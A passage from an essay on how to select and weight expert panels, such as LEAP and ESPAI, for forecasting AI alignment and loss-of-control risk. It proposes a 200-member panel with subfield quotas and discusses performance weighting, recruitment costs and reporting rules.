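Nine of the ten true values should have fallen within the overconfident expert's ranges, but six fell outside. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three. Even if the overconfident expert had three times the cautious expert's information score, the cautious expert would receive 96 per cent of the weight. With a common cut-off of 0.05, the overconfident expert would receive none.

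Cooke's evidence covers 58 studies and 615 experts. In 53 of the studies, a panel weighted by performance had a better combined score than an equally weighted one, although the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When researchers set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, performance weights still did better, by a margin that chance can't plausibly explain. Equal weights sometimes do better, as in a study of political violence with 16 experts, where they scored 0.46 and performance weights scored 0.23.

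A forecasting panel could easily adopt much of this. LEAP already asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on many questions. These make four bands, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. Three percentiles don't show how an expert handles extreme outcomes, but they would reveal ranges that are much too narrow.

LEAP's prizes for yes-or-no questions use the Brier score. Cooke argues that scores added up question by question can reward honesty but are a poor basis for weighting people. For example, someone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or every time.

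When analysts choose the cut-off that gives the best combined score, the model typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. That defeats the purpose of a panel meant to represent several kinds of knowledge, so using a low cut-off or calculating weights separately within each group suits alignment questions better. Ten test questions also reveal only large differences between experts.

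LEAP's public panel provides a hint of how much weighting forecasters by accuracy would change LEAP's forecasts. The institute divided 832 members of the panel into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, based on their answers to 24 earlier questions. The halves did not differ significantly on 50 per cent of 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28 per cent and more on 22 per cent. Choosing the more accurate people therefore wouldn't have moved the public's forecasts consistently in either direction, though the result may differ for experts.

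### Lessons from climate and pollution research

Climate scientists had their own dispute about rankings. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) took 1,372 researchers who had contributed to a United Nations climate assessment or signed public statements on either side of the climate debate, ranked them by their number of climate publications, and compared citations to their leading papers. Of the 200 with the most publications, only five were unconvinced that people had caused most of the recent warming. Critics replied that publication counts don't show who is right, and that a majority has more colleagues to review and cite its work.

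Both sides had a point, because they were partly answering different questions. The ranking was good evidence that the most active climate researchers agreed, but it wasn't independent evidence for their conclusion, since the agreement and the citations could have had the same source. The ranking also had an advantage over AI rankings because it counted publications about climate, the subject in dispute, whereas a list of top AI researchers mostly counts citations to work on other subjects.

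Morgan, who chooses experts to cover the range of serious opinion, also divides complicated questions among specialists. His *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014) describes a study of sulphur pollution from coal-fired power stations. His team asked atmospheric scientists how the pollution spreads and health experts how much harm it does, then combined the answers in one model. Disagreement among the health experts mattered most, and a single average from a mixed panel would have hidden that.

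This method suits alignment because few people understand every step of the argument. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions that experts who know both AI development and the fields where harm might occur are scarce and costly to question. Some participants therefore wanted to test AI systems as substitutes, while others worried that nobody had shown this works. Dividing a question among specialists reduces the shortage because nobody has to know everything.

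### A panel of 200

A panel for alignment questions could include equal numbers of experts in the four kinds of knowledge needed to forecast loss of control. It could also keep a small group of highly cited researchers for comparison.

| Group | Seats | Source of names | Reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who work on AI's abilities | 45 | Random recent first authors at machine-learning conferences, and listed contributors to large models | How soon AI could become able to take control |
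| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 45 | Authors of at least two safety papers, authors of company and institute reports, nominations | Whether training produces conflicting goals |
| Testers, security engineers and auditors | 45 | Staff pages of testing organisations, security conferences, first authors from a map of sub-areas, nominations | Whether developers notice and fix failures |
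| Lawyers, officials, political scientists and company risk managers | 45 | Random staff from policy institutes and regulators, law and politics journals, conference attendees | Whether companies and governments respond in time |
| Most cited AI researchers | 20 | An ordinary citation ranking | The whole forecast, for comparison with the other groups |

Every panellist would answer every question, but the main estimate for each step would come from the group that knows it best. Suppose the four groups give the figures from the earlier example, 80, 50, 50 and 25 per cent, for an overall chance of 5 per cent. If the alignment researchers put the last step at 50 per cent, using their figure instead raises the overall chance to 10 per cent. Publishing both results would show readers that the disagreement is about governments and companies, not neural networks. Sarma and colleagues argue that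 decision-makers need this kind of detail, especially whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

Four further rules would apply to the panel as a whole:

- At least 60 people would have six years' experience or less.
- At most 90 would live in North America, with at least 50 in Europe, 40 in Asia and 15 elsewhere.
- At least 40 would work at companies, half of them at companies that train the largest models.
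- No employer would have more than eight people, which reduces the risk that a few laboratories' shared mistakes dominate.

There would be more combinations of these traits than seats, so the organisers couldn't fill them all. They could send invitations in batches and aim each batch at the largest remaining shortage, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their second mailing.

The next table compares this panel with a list of the 200 most cited AI researchers. The estimates for the citation list are rough and come from the invented field with a 2012 starting date, the average citations of safety articles, and CSET's list of 217 American researchers.

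| Feature | Top 200 by citations | Panel of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Six years' experience or less | About 40 | At least 60 |
| Specialists in alignment, testing or oversight | At most about 20 | 90 |
| Specialists in law and policy | Almost none | 45 |
| Company staff | Perhaps 50, nearly all with famous papers | At least 40, some with no papers |
| People from the ten most common employers | About 120 | At most 80 |
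| Residents of North America | No limit | At most 90 |

The panel would be hard to recruit and expensive. About 7 per cent of the people on LEAP's lists took part (280 of 4,013), and 23 per cent fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. At those rates, organisers would need to invite about 3,700 people and recruit about 260 to have 200 left after two surveys. At LEAP's rate of pay, 200 experts would cost $400,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 for one round of ESPAI payments.

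The panel could also run short of people to invite. Filling the 45 alignment seats would take about 830 invitations, and Roytburg and Miller found only 1,233 authors with more than one paper purely on safety. Twenty seats is about the practical limit for staff of the leading companies, since LEAP invited 1,640 people from industry and ended up with 20 at five such companies. A shorter survey, or permission from employers to answer certain questions, might recruit more of them than extra money would.

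The groups could also learn from one another. In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds, reading anonymous summaries of the others' answers before revising their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured procedures like this as standard in high-stakes fields. Organisers should publish the first answers as well as the revised ones, because answers are no longer independent once the experts have read the same summary.

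### Are the quotas arbitrary?

Giving testers 45 seats rather than 30 is a matter of judgment, but so are the cut-off, the starting year and the list of topics in a citation ranking. Readers can't see how those choices affect a ranking's result, because nobody outside the list answers. With fixed groups, a reader who disagrees with the shares can recalculate the result with different ones.

Suppose the groups' average estimates of a catastrophe were 5 per cent for the ability researchers, 20 for the alignment researchers, 12 for the testers, 8 for the policy group and 4 for the most cited. Weighting everyone equally gives 10.5 per cent. Halving the weight of each alignment researcher gives 9.3. Using only the first two groups, and giving alignment researchers 6.4 per cent of the weight to match safety's share of recent conference papers, gives 6.0. In this example, modest changes to the quotas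 matter less than whether the panel is meant to describe the profession or to consult specialists.

The panel is poorly suited to describing the profession. To match that 6.4 per cent, the analyst would have to cut each alignment researcher's weight to about 0.13 and raise each ability researcher's to about 1.87. By Kish's formula, this would reduce the effective sample size from 90 to about 51. A survey like ESPAI would describe the profession better.

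### Can small groups say anything reliable?

If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 45 people has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4 points. A 20-point gap, like the one between the two camps in the eight-week debate, would stand out, but a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

Organisers should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons to make. An average from nine Asian residents in the testing group would have a standard error of almost 7 points, too large for most purposes, so regional comparisons should use the whole panel. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any sub-area with two or fewer ratings, but three ratings are hardly better than two. A minimum of about 20 would be safer, with smaller groups' answers shown as individual points instead of an average.

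Estimates from small groups of specialists are noisy, but leaving those groups out doesn't make a panel more accurate. If a top-200 list includes only three people who test models for deception, its overall average will look precise but barely reflect their forecasts.

### What if the question never resolves?

Performance weighting needs known outcomes, and forecasts about human extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time. Organisers can pair each long-term question with short-term ones about the same step. For detection, they could ask how many leading companies will publish tests for deception by the end of next year, or what share of planted faults an independent team will find in a model. These questions would be answered within months and could serve as Cooke's ten test questions.

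This has limited value, because participants' accuracy on near-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. Good forecasting scores on deception tests would justify more trust in someone's view of those tests, and perhaps a little more in their view of the third step, but they would be almost no reason to trust that person's predictions of how governments will behave in 2060.

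LEAP has another method for questions without a clear factual answer. When such a question is due, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value and use that as the outcome. In spring 2026, the institute asked whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance.

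If a panel judges the outcome it forecast, its membership affects both the forecast and the judgement. Panellists with a strict idea of general intelligence would forecast a late date and then confirm it by refusing to agree that the technology had arrived. For alignment questions, the organisers could ask a separate group to judge the outcome, or require agreement from a majority of each specialist group.

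### Reporting rules that cost little

Organisers who can't afford a new panel can still report their existing one more clearly. Publishing the sampling frame takes almost no extra work, because they already needed its rules to send the invitations. Readers should be able to see the databases, dates, topic lists and cut-offs, and how many names came from each source, though the names can stay private. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes its sampling frame in detail, so outsiders can find the topics missing from its list.

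Reporting response rates by group takes a few more hours. For each subfield, career stage, region and type of employer, the organisers should report how many people they invited, reached and heard from. The subfield breakdown is the important addition because neither ESPAI nor LEAP reports response rates for alignment researchers. The organisers should also report how many people in each group skipped each question, and how many of them did so because they had inside information.

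Panel organisers could report results under several weightings with only a few more lines of code. Useful versions would include unweighted answers, equal weight for each group, weights that match the makeup of the profession, and weights that exclude people with ties to any one movement. For risk questions, they should report both the mean and the median, since the median can stay the same even if the share of worried panelists doubles. They should apply weights consistently or say where they haven't. LEAP, for example, weights its headline figures but not its tests of whether groups differ.

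Releasing anonymous individual answers would let critics try any weighting they like, as ESPAI's data already do. But members of a small panel are easy to identify. If only one tester lives in Japan, her colleagues will know which answers are hers. Organisers can merge regions or career stages in the public file until every combination contains at least five people, and give researchers the full file under a confidentiality agreement.
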